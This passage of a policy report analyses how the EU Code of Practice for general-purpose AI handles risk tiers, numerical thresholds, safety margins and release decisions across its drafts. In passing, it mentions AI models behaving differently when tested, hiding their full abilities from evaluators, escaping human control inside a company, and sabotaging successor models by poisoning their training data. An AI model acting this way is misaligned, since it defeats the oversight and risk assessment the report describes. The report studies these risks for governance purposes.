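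The main reply is that a verbal judgment hides the same uncertainty. A provider that writes "the risk is low" also makes assumptions about the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they could do, but outsiders can't see them. Halstead and Righetti argue that explicit numbers with wide ranges are better than intuition alone. SaferAI's models support this. Murray and colleagues published their method and ranges, so readers can see that the fall in espionage risk is partly an error. Nobody could have found the mistake if they had written only that AI gives skilled spies little help.

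The critic of SaferAI answered part of this well by pointing out that experts who agree on each small step may still disagree about the total, because they disagree about how the steps fit together. If the organiser alone decides how to combine the steps, the final range leaves out much of the real uncertainty. Using several models with different structures, as weather forecasters do, would help, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends this.

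The reply about words supports numerical estimates more convincingly than numerical limits. A provider can publish an estimate with its whole range, but applying a limit means deciding whether the model passes or fails. Judging the model by the upper end of the range is safer, but it requires a best estimate well below the limit. If the upper end is ten times the best estimate, a model needs a best estimate of 1 in 100,000 or less to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000.

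Even the upper end may be too low, because researchers account for only some of the ways a model could do harm. The workshop participants thought that many current methods therefore give a minimum for the total risk. A minimum can prove that a model is over a limit, but not that it is under one.

Using AI models as experts can make the range of risk estimates look narrower than it should be. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared AI models' answers about the risk of an existential catastrophe with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8% for the AI models and from 0% to 70% for the researchers. The AI models' closer agreement doesn't mean they know more, since they learned from much of the same text. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests panels of AI models against the known results of hacking benchmarks.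 This check is useful, but it covers how well AI agents do on set tasks, not how much damage real attackers cause.

### Estimates made to pass

A provider could lower its risk estimate through defensible choices, without writing anything false. For ransomware against small companies, it could use simulated experts, whose estimate of the increase in risk may be less than a tenth of human experts' estimate. It could also report the median, or leave out a scenario it considers far-fetched.

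A regulator can prevent some of this by setting the method before anyone knows the result, including who makes the estimate, which scenarios count and which part of the range applies. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also suggests that no organisation should both advise and audit the same developer, and that someone other than the developer could assign auditors at random.

Verbal thresholds are no better than numerical ones because, as SaferAI points out, companies can easily reinterpret them once they become inconvenient. But an inaccurate numerical threshold may do more harm than a vague verbal one if the public takes it as proof of safety.

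### The Code's four risks compared

The final Code names four risks that signatories always have to assess. Researchers have made very uneven progress on them:

| Risk | What estimates can draw on | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Incident data, a shared catalogue of attack steps, realistic tests, several worked models | No check against real incidents, few precedents for the largest attacks |
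| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Laboratory trials, expert surveys and a few past cases, mostly for biology | No shared catalogue of steps, very few attacks |
| Loss of control | Analysis of possible causes, warning signs, general expert opinion | No past catastrophe, and models may behave differently in tests |
| Harmful manipulation | Little published modelling | No shared catalogue of steps, no obvious unit of harm |

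Risk estimation is clearly most mature for cyber offence. Biological risk comes second, and the laboratory trial provides some of the best evidence on a single step. SaferAI is now extending its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Most researchers studying loss of control are still trying to describe the danger. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) adapts a method from safety engineering to find possible causes but does not assign them probabilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes watching for warning signs, as intelligence agencies do. In *Engineering a Safer World*, a researcher who worked on the question at the UK's AI Security Institute calls the concept "quite slippery". SaferAI says its own approach to this risk will be more qualitative.

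Harmful manipulation has the least published work, and there seems to be no model for it comparable to those for cyberattacks or epidemics. Research on it may catch up faster than research on loss of control, because researchers can measure how well an AI model changes people's minds. They would still have to decide how to quantify the harm of, say, a manipulated election.

A numerical limit on cyber offence would therefore be the easiest to defend, at least for kinds of attack that are already common. A regulator could set limits today for loss of control and harmful manipulation, but nobody could say with any confidence whether a model met them.

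## How the wording changed from the first draft to the last

Neither the three drafts of the Code nor the final text contained a figure for acceptable risk. The second draft came closest to a common limit. It would have had signatories use a common scale where possible and follow any AI Office guidance on how much risk is unacceptable. The drafters removed the common scale in the third draft (March 2025) and did not restore it in the final text.

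| | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final text (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level that marks too much risk | A tier that is "intolerable" without safeguards | An "unacceptable" tier for every identified risk | An "unacceptable" tier for selected risks | No "unacceptable" tier, but at least one tier that the model has not reached |
| Possible basis for tiers | Severity of dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk | Capabilities, scenarios, expected harm, or scale and type of use | Capabilities, tendencies, outcomes, scenarios, expected harm or numerical risk estimates | Capabilities, with other measures as an optional addition |
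| Common scale | None | Where possible | Removed | None |
| AI Office guidance in the clause on tiers | None | Signatories follow it, including on the unacceptable level | Named alongside recognised best practice | None |
| Form of risk estimates | Not specified | Numbers or words | Numbers where possible and appropriate | Numbers or words |
| Performance indicators | Planned | Included, most with targets | Removed | None |

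### An open question in the first draft

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) left most details for later. Under Sub-Measure 9.3, signatories would sort a model's dangerous capabilities, dangerous tendencies and other sources of risk into "tiers of severity". At least one tier had to mark a level of risk that was "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards".

The clause did not specify who would decide what was intolerable. In a box below it, the chairs asked participants what the tiers should be, and whether a standard or a consensus was already forming. They were probably considering tiers that all signatories would share, because they would have had less reason to ask if each provider were to write its own. The question did not imply that the tiers would be numerical.

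The chairs also asked whether "severity" was the right word, since the Act defines risk as the combination of probability and severity. Tiers based on severity alone would not distinguish a one-in-ten chance of a million deaths from a one-in-a-billion chance of the same disaster. Another clause in the draft required signatories to work out how probable each path to harm was, but the clause on tiers did not use the result.

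Participants had two weeks to comment, and the chairs received 354 responses. They published the next draft three weeks after the deadline.

### The common scale in the second draft

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) replaced "tiers of severity" with "risk tiers". Under Measure 4.2, each signatory would describe and justify its tiers in its Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out how it manages systemic risk. Every identified risk needed a tier at which it would be unacceptable, "potentially in the absence of appropriate safety and security mitigations".

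The measure then went further than any other version of the Code. Signatories would define their tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible. To that end, they would follow any AI Office guidance, including guidance on which level of risk was unacceptable.

The sentence about guidance would have let the AI Office set a common limit later, which the scale alone would not have done. For example, if the AI Office had published guidance that a greater than 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a thousand deaths was unacceptable, a signatory would have had to adopt that limit or explain why the guidance did not apply to it. The AI Office could also have described the unacceptable level as a capability, or never issued guidance.

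The common scale also conflicted with another sentence in the same measure, which let signatories define tiers by model capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm, the expected scale and type of use, or a combination. One provider could have defined its tiers by expected deaths per year and another by the share of hacking tasks its model completes. Putting both sets of tiers on one scale would have required a risk model that converts test results into deaths. Because the common scale applied only "where possible", many signatories would not have had to attempt this.

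The chairs did not explain why they added the common scale. In their note on the changes, they wrote only that some respondents had found the scope and structure of the Framework unclear, and that the new measures should "better clarify the role of risk tiers". They also warned readers not to treat anything in the draft as settled. They wrote that they had spent their time refining individual provisions and had done less to make the parts fit together.

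### Numbers that measured effort

The second draft did contain many numbers, in the form of key performance indicators. These are some of those in the part on systemic risk:

| What the indicator measured | Target |
|---|---|
| Identified risks that have an unacceptable tier, with an explanation of how the provider chose it | 100% |
| Tiers with a description of mitigations, or a statement that none exist yet | 100% |
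| Tests relevant to the highest tier that the provider repeats every six months | 100% |
| Tests for the highest tier that count as state of the art | 80% |
| Tests for the highest tier that someone has reproduced | 50% |
| Engineering hours spent on drawing out a model's full abilities in tests for the highest tiers, compared with the company's largest non-safety project | 75% |

These indicators measured whether a provider had taken certain steps and how thoroughly, but none of them limited the risk itself. A provider that set its threshold for unacceptable risk at a 1-in-10 yearly chance of catastrophe would have met the first target, and so would one that set it at 1 in a million, provided that both explained their choice.

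A drafting principle in the first and second drafts also allowed the Code to attach several indicators to a severe risk. A provider would then have to act to reduce the risk or "robustly demonstrate an extremely rare likelihood of severe risk eventuating". This is the closest any draft came to a general limit on probability. The drafters never gave "extremely rare" a numerical value, unlike aviation regulators, who gave one to "extremely improbable".

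In December the chairs expected the final Code to have more detailed indicators. By March they had dropped all the indicators and told participants not to expect any in the final version. They removed the sentence about an "extremely rare likelihood" at the same time, most likely because it described what the indicators were for.

The chairs gave their reasons in notes throughout the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They most often wrote that the indicators were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning a provider could meet the target without achieving its purpose. For example, a provider with twelve tests for its highest tier, eight of them state of the art, scores 67%, but it could reach the 80% target by dropping two of the older tests.

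In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage suggested scrapping the target for engineering hours. He estimated that a large company with a serious safety programme could meet almost all of the draft's systemic-risk provisions with at most three more employees. The exception was this target, under which a company whose largest project occupied 200 engineers would need the equivalent of 150 to draw out its models' abilities in tests. Brundage thought companies would have to nearly double their engineering staff or drastically cut their other work to meet it.

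The chairs' explanation for removing it resembles his argument. They wrote that counting engineering hours "seemed inappropriate for the size and organisational structure" of many providers, and added that it would not have been sufficient. They may have read his post, or others may have raised the same obvious objection in the 336 responses to the second draft.

Brundage asked the chairs to soften one indicator rather than remove them all. It required a company's assessments of its own compliance to "yield a positive result", which he thought would reward companies for flattering themselves. He also complained that a promise to give evaluators deeper access to models had no indicator and so might achieve little. He did not mention the common scale or a numerical limit on risk.

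By February 2025, Google had complained that the indicators "set perverse incentives". In March, the chairs wrote that the indicators on sharing safety tools might have created "perverse incentives". Companies could have made the same complaint to the chairs directly, in the survey or the provider workshops. The shared phrase is weak evidence of influence, because it is a standard expression for targets that backfire.

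### The acceptance criteria in the third draft

Measure II.1.2 of the third draft replaced the old clause on tiers. It required each signatory to "describe and justify the criteria" by which it would decide whether a model's systemic risk was acceptable. The main conditions were:

- The criteria had to cover every systemic risk that the provider identified.
- For selected types of risk, they had to include measurable tiers. A provider could define these by capabilities, tendencies, harmful outcomes or scenarios, "expected harm, quantitative estimates of risk or combinations thereof".
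- At least one of these tiers had to mark an unacceptable risk, "particularly in the absence of appropriate safety and security mitigations".
- The provider also had to describe how it would recognise an unacceptable risk independently of the tiers.
- The criteria had to align with best practices endorsed by recognised international bodies or groups of experts, "or AI Office guidance where available".

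The chairs removed the common scale, writing in their summary of changes that they did so "because it contradicted the flexibility afforded to Signatories" to define tiers in different ways.

The contradiction was real, but the chairs could have resolved it by keeping the scale and restricting the choice of tiers. They could also have required a common scale for only one type of risk, most obviously cyber offence, which researchers can estimate best. Their explanation therefore accounts for why they changed the measure, but not why they preferred flexibility to comparability.

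The sentence on AI Office guidance also became weaker, and the chairs did not comment on the change. It no longer mentioned the unacceptable level of risk. Because of the word "or", a signatory could also have argued that it was enough to follow best practices endorsed by some other body.

The same draft nevertheless put more emphasis on numbers elsewhere. It required providers to state their risk estimates in quantitative terms "where possible and appropriate". For the selected risks, they had to use their best efforts to express the estimates through numerical indicators that tracked how close a model was to each tier. They also had to quantify their safety margin where possible. One example of a risk estimate in the draft was "our model has an X% likelihood of causing €Y in losses".

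Under the third draft, a provider could have set its own complete numerical limit as its unacceptable tier, such as "a yearly chance above 1 in 10,000 that our model causes a thousand deaths". But the drafters' own examples of tiers contained no probabilities. For cyber offence, the unacceptable tier was a model that can fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state, at or below the cost of human experts. For loss of control, it was a model that sabotages future models, for instance by poisoning their training data. The chairs added that the examples only illustrated the structure of a tier and that the chairs did not endorse their content.

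The draft also addressed the objection that providers can treat a limit as permission to stop reducing risk. Measure II.5.1 required a provider that found a risk acceptable to still consider whether the remaining risk warranted further mitigation. The final commitment on risk acceptance does not include this step.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, welcomed the new acceptance criteria because they made release decisions more transparent. In their published complaints about the third draft, civil society groups focused mostly on fundamental rights, whistleblowers and independent assessment. If any group protested publicly at the loss of the common scale, the protest attracted little attention.

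### The final text

The drafters rewrote the tiers again before July. In the final version, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), Measure 4.1 requires providers to define tiers by model capabilities. The tiers "may additionally incorporate model propensities, risk estimates, and/or other suitable metrics".

The third draft allowed providers to define a risk tier by probability alone, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm per year, but the final Code does not. The provider must now name a capability, such as giving untrained people substantial help with a biological weapon, and may then add a probability. A provider can use criteria other than tiers only if tiers do not suit the risk and the risk is not one of the four that every signatory must assess.

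The final text also dropped the preference for numerical risk estimates. The third draft had accepted verbal estimates only where numbers were insufficient or inadequate for the type of risk. In the final text, estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", and the examples include a score of "moderate".

The final text no longer requires an "unacceptable" tier. Providers must instead define at least one tier that the model has not reached and explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. This is not necessarily weaker. The "unacceptable" label was misleading in the third draft's cyber example, where a model could reach that tier if sufficiently strong security was in place first. The final text separates what a model can do from whether the risk is acceptable once safeguards are in place. But it does not require providers to label any tier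 as the point where they would have to stop.

### Why the wording changed

The chairs' notes are the best evidence of why the wording changed between the second and third drafts. The chairs gave one reason for removing the common scale and several for removing the indicators. They may have had other reasons that they did not publish, but the ones they gave are plausible. The common scale contradicted the sentence beside it, and the chairs had admitted in December that the parts of the draft did not yet fit together. Brundage also thought that the rushed schedule had left work unfinished in each version.

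The notes are less useful for showing who influenced the chairs. They often refer to "stakeholder feedback" without identifying who was behind a given change. The European Commission likewise attributed the improvements in the third draft to feedback on the second, without identifying whose feedback led to which change. The chairs credited feedback for one decision about tiers, making them optional outside the list of selected risks, but not for the removal of the common scale.

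Providers may well have objected to the scale. It would have made it easy to see which company tolerated the most risk, and the clause about guidance would have let the AI Office influence where each company stopped. Providers could raise this in their own workshops with the chairs, which left little public record. So it is reasonable to guess that they had the scale removed, but no known document supports this.

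Both removals had happened by 11 March 2025, so the political pressure of that spring came too late to explain them. It could have affected the final text, which the chairs were still writing. Microsoft and seven members of the European Parliament criticised the third draft that spring, and by July European companies were calling for a delay to the rules. None of this pressure is known to have concerned the wording on tiers or the preference for numbers.

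The chairs published no notes explaining their changes after the third draft. In their closing statement, included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but don't connect them to any provision. The legal constraints could include the lack of any basis in the Act for a limit on risk. They could just as well concern gaps in the law that protects whistleblowers, which the chairs also discuss in the statement.

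There is a better clue in one of the notes from March. The third draft narrowed providers' duty to forecast when their models will reach new tiers, so that it covered only dangerous capabilities. The chairs explained that, according to stakeholders, outcomes such as widespread economic damage "are harder to predict than capabilities". The same argument would support defining the tiers themselves by capabilities, as the final text does, and would also explain why a numerical risk estimate became optional. This is an inference, but the chairs are known to have accepted the argument a few months before the final text.

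### Whether advocates of numbers changed the text

No change in the four texts can be traced to advocacy for numbers. Three additions are possible candidates, and two of them did not last:

- The common scale appeared in December 2024 and was gone by March 2025.
- The preference for numerical risk estimates appeared in March 2025 and was gone by July.
- The requirement that tiers be measurable also appeared in March, and it is still in the final text.

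Of all the changes, the common scale looks most like a response to civil-society pressure, because it appeared directly after the first round of comments and is what someone worried about incomparable limits would have wanted. But the chairs had asked in November whether a standard for tiers was emerging, so they may have been answering their own question. The idea could also have come from Anderljung's and Ziosi's own research on risk thresholds.

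There is slightly more evidence about numerical estimates. In a note on the third draft's risk estimation measure, the chairs wrote that they had clarified the measure "based on stakeholder feedback". They had also added examples and brought back risk indicators from the first draft. Stakeholders therefore asked for more clarity about estimates, but nothing in the note shows that anyone asked for numbers.

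The drafters gave no reason for requiring measurable tiers. The requirement fits the wish for measurable stopping points that SaferAI's Campos expressed after publication, but it also fits a general wish among the drafters for clear rules. A tier can be measurable without any estimate of how likely harm is, so the requirement would be a modest success for someone who had asked for a limit on probability.

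Respondents to the *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) stated what kind of organisation they represented and which sections they were commenting on. Anyone with access to the responses could therefore check whether a civil society group had proposed a common scale before the drafters wrote one into Measure 4.2, and whether providers then asked the drafters to remove it.

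## What the final chapter requires and what it leaves to providers

A provider that signs the final chapter commits to a fixed series of steps that ends with the provider deciding whether its model's risks are acceptable. The chapter regulates in some detail how the provider makes that decision, but it sets no level of risk that the provider must judge unacceptable.

| Step | Fixed for every signatory | Left to the provider |
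|---|---|---|
| Model the risk (Measure 3.3) | Trace how the model could lead to harm, with state-of-the-art methods | Which scenarios to include, and in how much detail |
| Estimate the risk (3.4) | Cover both probability and severity | Whether to use numbers or words |
| Set acceptance criteria (4.1) | For the four named risks, use measurable tiers based at least on capabilities, including one that the model has not reached | Where the tiers lie, and what counts as acceptable |
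| Allow for error (4.1) | Apply a safety margin to every risk | The size of the margin |
| Decide (4.2) | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | How to make them acceptable |
| Give reasons (1.1 and 7.2) | Justify the criteria in the Framework and the decision in the Model Report | The argument |

### From scenarios to risk estimates

For each systemic risk, the provider first writes scenarios describing how the model could lead to harm, and Measure 3.3 requires it to build a risk model on them. The chapter's glossary, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, defines risk modelling as a structured way of specifying the "pathways" to a harm and does not mention probabilities. The invented cyberattack calculation would qualify, and a written account of the same four steps without percentages might too.

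Probability comes in with Measure 3.4, under which the provider must estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. It can do this in numbers, in words or in a mixture of the two. The measure gives three examples:

- a score, such as "moderate" or "critical",
- a pair of verbal ratings, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact,
- a pair of numerical ranges, one for the probability and one for the damage in euros.

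A single score doesn't show probability and severity separately. Two providers could both write "moderate", one because a disaster is very unlikely and the other because the damage would be small.

In his AI Frontiers essay, Papadatos of SaferAI still considers risk modelling and estimation a major advance. Companies had typically only compared test results with capability thresholds. At one point he describes the duty as quantifying probability and severity, which is too strong, but he later says that qualitative formats are enough.

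The estimation methods must be "at least state-of-the-art", which could make purely verbal estimates harder to defend over time. Campos expects the AI Office to revise what counts as state of the art from time to time, and he thinks good research could become a requirement within 8 to 12 months. SaferAI's numerical models of cyberattacks are an obvious candidate. But the measure explicitly allows qualitative estimates, so a provider could run a numerical model and still report the result as "moderate". Even with better methods, the provider would still choose how much risk to accept.

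### Tiers, acceptance criteria and the safety margin

Next, the provider compares the risk with its acceptance criteria. These criteria must include tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

Suppose a provider bases its tiers for cyber offence on how often a model completes a simulated attack on a company network: less than 20% of the time, 20% to 60%, and more than 60%. A model that succeeds 40% of the time is in the middle tier, so the top tier satisfies the rule that there must be a tier the model has not reached. If the next model succeeds 70% of the time, the provider has to add a higher tier. The provider can keep extending the scale in this way without ever naming a tier at which it would stop.

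The glossary does not define "measurable". A success rate on a fixed test clearly counts. "Substantial help to a novice" might count if the provider specified a trial to measure it, but would be hard to defend without one.

The glossary describes each tier as corresponding to a certain level of systemic risk, but providers don't have to show the correspondence in figures. In April 2026, Marta Ziosi, who had helped draft the chapter, and her colleagues still listed how to define acceptance criteria "meaningfully tied to harms" as an open problem. So at least one of the chapter's drafters does not think capability tiers have solved it.

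The same paper notes that capability-based criteria suit some risks poorly, such as risks to fundamental rights, because a model's test performance does not reveal them. The chapter lets a provider use other criteria for a risk outside the four named ones, such as discrimination, if tiers are unsuitable. It makes no such exception for harmful manipulation, one of the four, although researchers have done less to model it than any of the other three.

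The provider must then decide whether each risk and the "overall systemic risk" are acceptable. With numerical estimates, it can add the risks up. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe through each of four independent risks, the overall chance is about 1 in 2,500. Three "moderates" and a "low" can't be added in a comparable way, and the chapter doesn't suggest how to combine them. The overall risk also covers only one model, so nobody has to add up the risks from different providers.

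Every acceptance decision has to include a safety margin that is "appropriate" for the risk. The provider must consider three reasons why its assessment could be too optimistic:

1. The risk may grow after the assessment, for instance because the model gains new capabilities.
2. The assessment may be wrong, for instance because testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities.
3. The safeguards may fail, for instance because attackers find a way around them.

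Under the second point, the chapter mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A provider that relies on virologists' forecasts should therefore take into account that virologists greatly overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory trial.

A provider that cannot find a qualified outside evaluator must also account for the extra uncertainty. None of these rules sets a minimum size for the margin.

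### The duty not to proceed

Measure 4.2 is the strictest part of the process. It allows a provider to continue developing, selling or using a model only if the provider has found the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the provider must deal with them before continuing.

The provider can hold the model back, restrict access to it, or withdraw it if it is already on sale, without having to abandon it. The provider then adds safeguards and repeats the whole assessment until the safeguards are sufficient, at which point the model can go on the market.

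The measure does not distinguish between provisional and lasting safeguards, so a provider may proceed with a provisional one if it can justify the remaining risk as acceptable. Campos may therefore be optimistic in reading the measure as stopping companies from releasing a model with a provisional safeguard when the proper one isn't ready.

The duty also has a gap in covering loss of control. Papadatos points out that the AI Act covers only models that a provider places on the EU market. A company therefore doesn't have to apply the Code to a model it builds solely for its own research, even though such a model could escape human control inside the company.

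### Giving reasons and changing the criteria

The provider has to justify itself in two documents. One is the general Framework under Measure 1.1, which explains the criteria, describes the safeguards the provider would need at each tier, and estimates when the provider's models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.

Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report must give a detailed justification of why a particular model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The provider must also state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For example, a provider might write that its case depends on a filter that nobody has yet learned to bypass. If someone publishes a way around the filter, the provider has to update the report.

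The provider sends the AI Office its Framework within five business days of the company's final approval, and the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers a provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may submit the full report up to 15 business days late. It must still provide the justification on time in an interim report, but the risk estimates can come later, so the AI Office may have to read the justification before it sees the estimates behind it. The chapter does not require the provider to wait for the AI Office's approval before release.

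Providers choose their own risk tolerance, but they have to do so in advance. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that studies security and technology, saw this timing as the main value of the rules because it ensures that providers "cannot adjust their level of tolerance flexibly ahead of deployment decisions".

The official text by Samwald and colleagues requires a provider to approve its Framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. But Measure 1.3 lets the provider update the Framework "as appropriate", as long as it records how and why in a changelog. A provider that expects its next model to exceed a tier could therefore move the tier a month before release and explain the change. It could not hide the change from the AI Office, and the new Framework would still have to be state of the art.

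It is less clear how the Code treats a change made in the last two weeks before a release, because Measure 1.3 doesn't repeat the deadline when it covers updates. Campos recalls that in 2025, before the Code was in force, Anthropic loosened one of its security standards ten days before releasing a model. If the deadline also applies to revised Frameworks, such a change would now come too late for that model.

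The public may not learn of a change. Signatories have to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. CSET criticised this because it limits outside scrutiny. Limited publication also weakens the restraint that comes from publishing a limit in advance.

### One model, two decisions

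The invented cyberattack example shows how much the chapter leaves open. In it, testers succeed at the third step of the attack 16% of the time with the model's help. The model would add 0.6 successful attacks per year without a safeguard, but a filter stops 90% of them.

Suppose two signatories, A and B, have each developed this model with the same filter. They agree on the risk model and the test results, and both consider the model's other risks acceptable.

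| Measure | Signatory A | Signatory B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model (3.3) | The four steps of the attack | The same |
| Estimate (3.4) | Probability "unlikely", impact "high" | A 3–12% chance per year of €10–50 million in damage |
| Tiers (4.1) | Success at the third step below 12%, from 12% to 20%, and above 20% | The same |
| Rule for the middle tier (4.1) | Acceptable if the filter stops at least 80% of added attacks | Acceptable if the filter stops at least 95% of added attacks |
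| Safety margin (4.1) | Treats the filter as stopping 85% of added attacks instead of 90% | The same |
| Decision (4.2) | Releases the model | Holds it back until the filter is better |

Both providers have followed every measure. Their tiers are measurable and based on a capability, and the model has not reached the top tier. Both have applied a safety margin and done what their own criteria require.

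A and B disagree only about how much risk is acceptable. If the filter stops 80% of the added attacks, as A requires, the model would add 0.12 attacks per year, or about one every eight years. If it stops 95%, as B requires, the model would add 0.03, or about one every 33 years. A therefore tolerates four times as much risk from this model as B does, but neither has to write down either figure. The 80% requirement would sound strict to someone who read only A's Framework.

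Different safety margins alone could also have led the companies to opposite decisions. Suppose both required the filter to stop at least 88% of added attacks. If A subtracted one percentage point for error, it would count the filter as stopping 89% and release the model. If B subtracted five points, it would count the filter as stopping 85% and not release the model.

A must defend its decision in the Model Report, where it could argue that the model adds little to the one successful attack per year that happens without it. The AI Office may find that argument weak, but the chapter contains no figure that would prove A wrong. B does not have to submit a Model Report until it releases the model, so the AI Office might never see in detail why a more cautious company reached the opposite conclusion.

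### Does the Code leave risk tolerance to "qualitative judgment"?

When deciding whether its risks are acceptable, a signatory can describe them in words, choose a margin that seems sensible and explain in prose why the result is acceptable. It never has to state a probability, either as an estimate or as a limit.

The summary is too strong in three respects. For the four named risks, a provider must use measurable tiers rather than a general impression that a model seems safe. It can also be more quantitative than the chapter requires, for example by adding a yearly probability to a capability tier. Finally, the criteria it chooses must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk.

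The last restriction rules out absurd criteria, such as a provider placing its only unreached tier at a model that designs and launches a nuclear attack unaided, and declaring everything below it acceptable. That tier might be measurable, but nobody could seriously call it suitable for managing the risk. One of the chapter's recitals also requires signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Campos sees the same protection in the chapter's structure, because each measure serves a broader commitment, which makes it harder to satisfy a measure's wording while defeating its purpose. These protections work against extreme cases, but they would not settle whether A or B was right.

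The final chapter requires measurable risk tiers, but not quantitative risk indicators or thresholds for unacceptable risk. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) overstates the requirements when it says the Code mandates "unacceptable risk thresholds, and quantitative risk indicators" as well as measurable tiers. Its description resembles the third draft.

Each provider chooses its own risk tolerance and does not have to express it as a probability. It must connect that tolerance to measurable capabilities, at least for the four named risks.

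The drafters set common figures elsewhere. Signatories must protect their models against theft by insiders and by outside groups. The glossary describes such an outside group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. This requirement applies to all signatories, except for models less capable than one that anybody can already download. The figures describe the attacker but set no limit on the acceptable likelihood of theft. The drafters wrote no similar description of the harm a model may cause.

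The final chapter also includes a kind of relative standard. A provider can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" if, among other conditions, it scores no higher than a reference model on the relevant tests. Any model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as the reference if the provider knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The provider then does not have to get an outside evaluation of the new model or publish a summary of its Model Report. For this purpose, the chapter treats the risk from models of mid-2025 as acceptable by default. The exemption is of little use for a provider's most advanced models, which are usually more capable than their predecessors.

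### Quantitative safety guarantees

The word "quantitative" appears again, in Measure 5.1, where a reader could mistake it for a limit on risk. The measure requires appropriate safeguards and lists eight examples. The sixth is "techniques that provide high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees concerning the model's behaviour". Other examples include filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse certain requests and initially giving access only to vetted users.

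A provider can choose any of these or something else, so it doesn't have to offer a quantitative guarantee. The measure also sets no figure that a guarantee would have to reach.

Even a very good guarantee would not replace an acceptance criterion. Suppose a provider could prove that its model answers at most one in a million dangerous requests of a certain kind. If people made 50 million such requests a year, the model might still answer 50 of them. The provider would still have to estimate how much harm those answers could do and decide whether to accept it. The guarantee would make the estimate more reliable, which could justify a smaller safety margin.

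### Reactions to the published text

SaferAI was among the chapter's strongest supporters. Papadatos called it "a massive step in the right direction" and particularly liked that companies have to define their tiers in advance. He called for later laws to set explicit thresholds, as aviation does, but conceded that they were hard to define for all AI risks.

That still leaves the option of starting with a single risk, such as cyber offence. Papadatos also doubted that fines would deter companies that already spend far more than they earn. This problem would affect a numerical limit as much as the present rules.

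CSET was also positive, judging the chapter's measures much more rigorous than companies' practices at the time, when acceptable levels of risk were "almost universally undefined". It noted that people differ in how much risk they will tolerate, but did not ask for a common limit.

The sharpest criticism of the acceptance rules came from the Dutch organisation ALLAI, which had taken part in the drafting. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* rejected the idea that any systemic risk could be acceptable and welcomed the drafters' removal of the "unacceptable" tier. In its view, earlier drafts would have let dangerous models progress too far, because they called for intervention only when a model was going to reach that tier and no effective safeguard existed.

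ALLAI's objection to acceptable risk is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, which requires providers to mitigate systemic risk, not eliminate it. ALLAI could not see when it would be acceptable to release a model shown to be capable of enabling large cyberattacks or making biological weapons easier to develop. Taken literally, this position would probably keep some leading models of 2026 off the market, since they can already complete a simulated attack on a company network.

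ALLAI's other objection, that the acceptability of risks to society "should not be determined by commercial actors", is much stronger. This is essentially the case for a public limit, but ALLAI didn't want that limit to be a number. Its examples amount to a ban on certain capabilities for everyone. It also wanted providers that release a model despite a systemic risk to have to show how the public benefits, which the acceptance rules don't require. That would at least give the AI Office a way to distinguish a model that speeds up medical research from one that writes advertisements.

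Not every group that wanted changes was concerned with acceptable risk. Partnership on AI, which had contributed to the drafting, welcomed the text in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* and asked for more guidance on identifying risks and on outside evaluation. It also wanted an update to the compute threshold that determines which models the chapter covers.

The Future of Life Institute does not seem to have commented on the lack of a numerical limit, but in November 2025 it used the chapter as a standard for assessing companies' safety policies. Its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) paraphrases Measure 4.1 as a duty to set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk" for every identified risk. This goes further than the measure, which requires measurable tiers but lets the provider explain in words which are acceptable. For risks outside the named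 four, the measure may not even require tiers. The institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) accurately paraphrases Measure 4.2 as a "go/no-go" decision based on acceptability.

The chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the chapter called it the best framework of its kind in the world. Their closing statement, which the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text, does not mention numerical limits either. It is mostly a list of what the Commission should do next:

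- review and update the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases,
- publish guidance on how to comply as the technology changes,
- increase the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and the whole team that implements the Act to 200,
- recruit technical experts faster and pay them more,
- set up a unit to follow developments in the most advanced AI.

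The requests for staff matter most for risk tolerance. If the chapter contained a common limit, the AI Office would mainly have to check whether a provider's estimate was honest and its method sound. Under the present rules, it also has to judge whether each provider's own tiers, margin and reasons are good enough. The chairs praised the office's existing staff but warned that they were too few and constantly faced urgent deadlines.

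## How providers have set their criteria and what the AI Office can check

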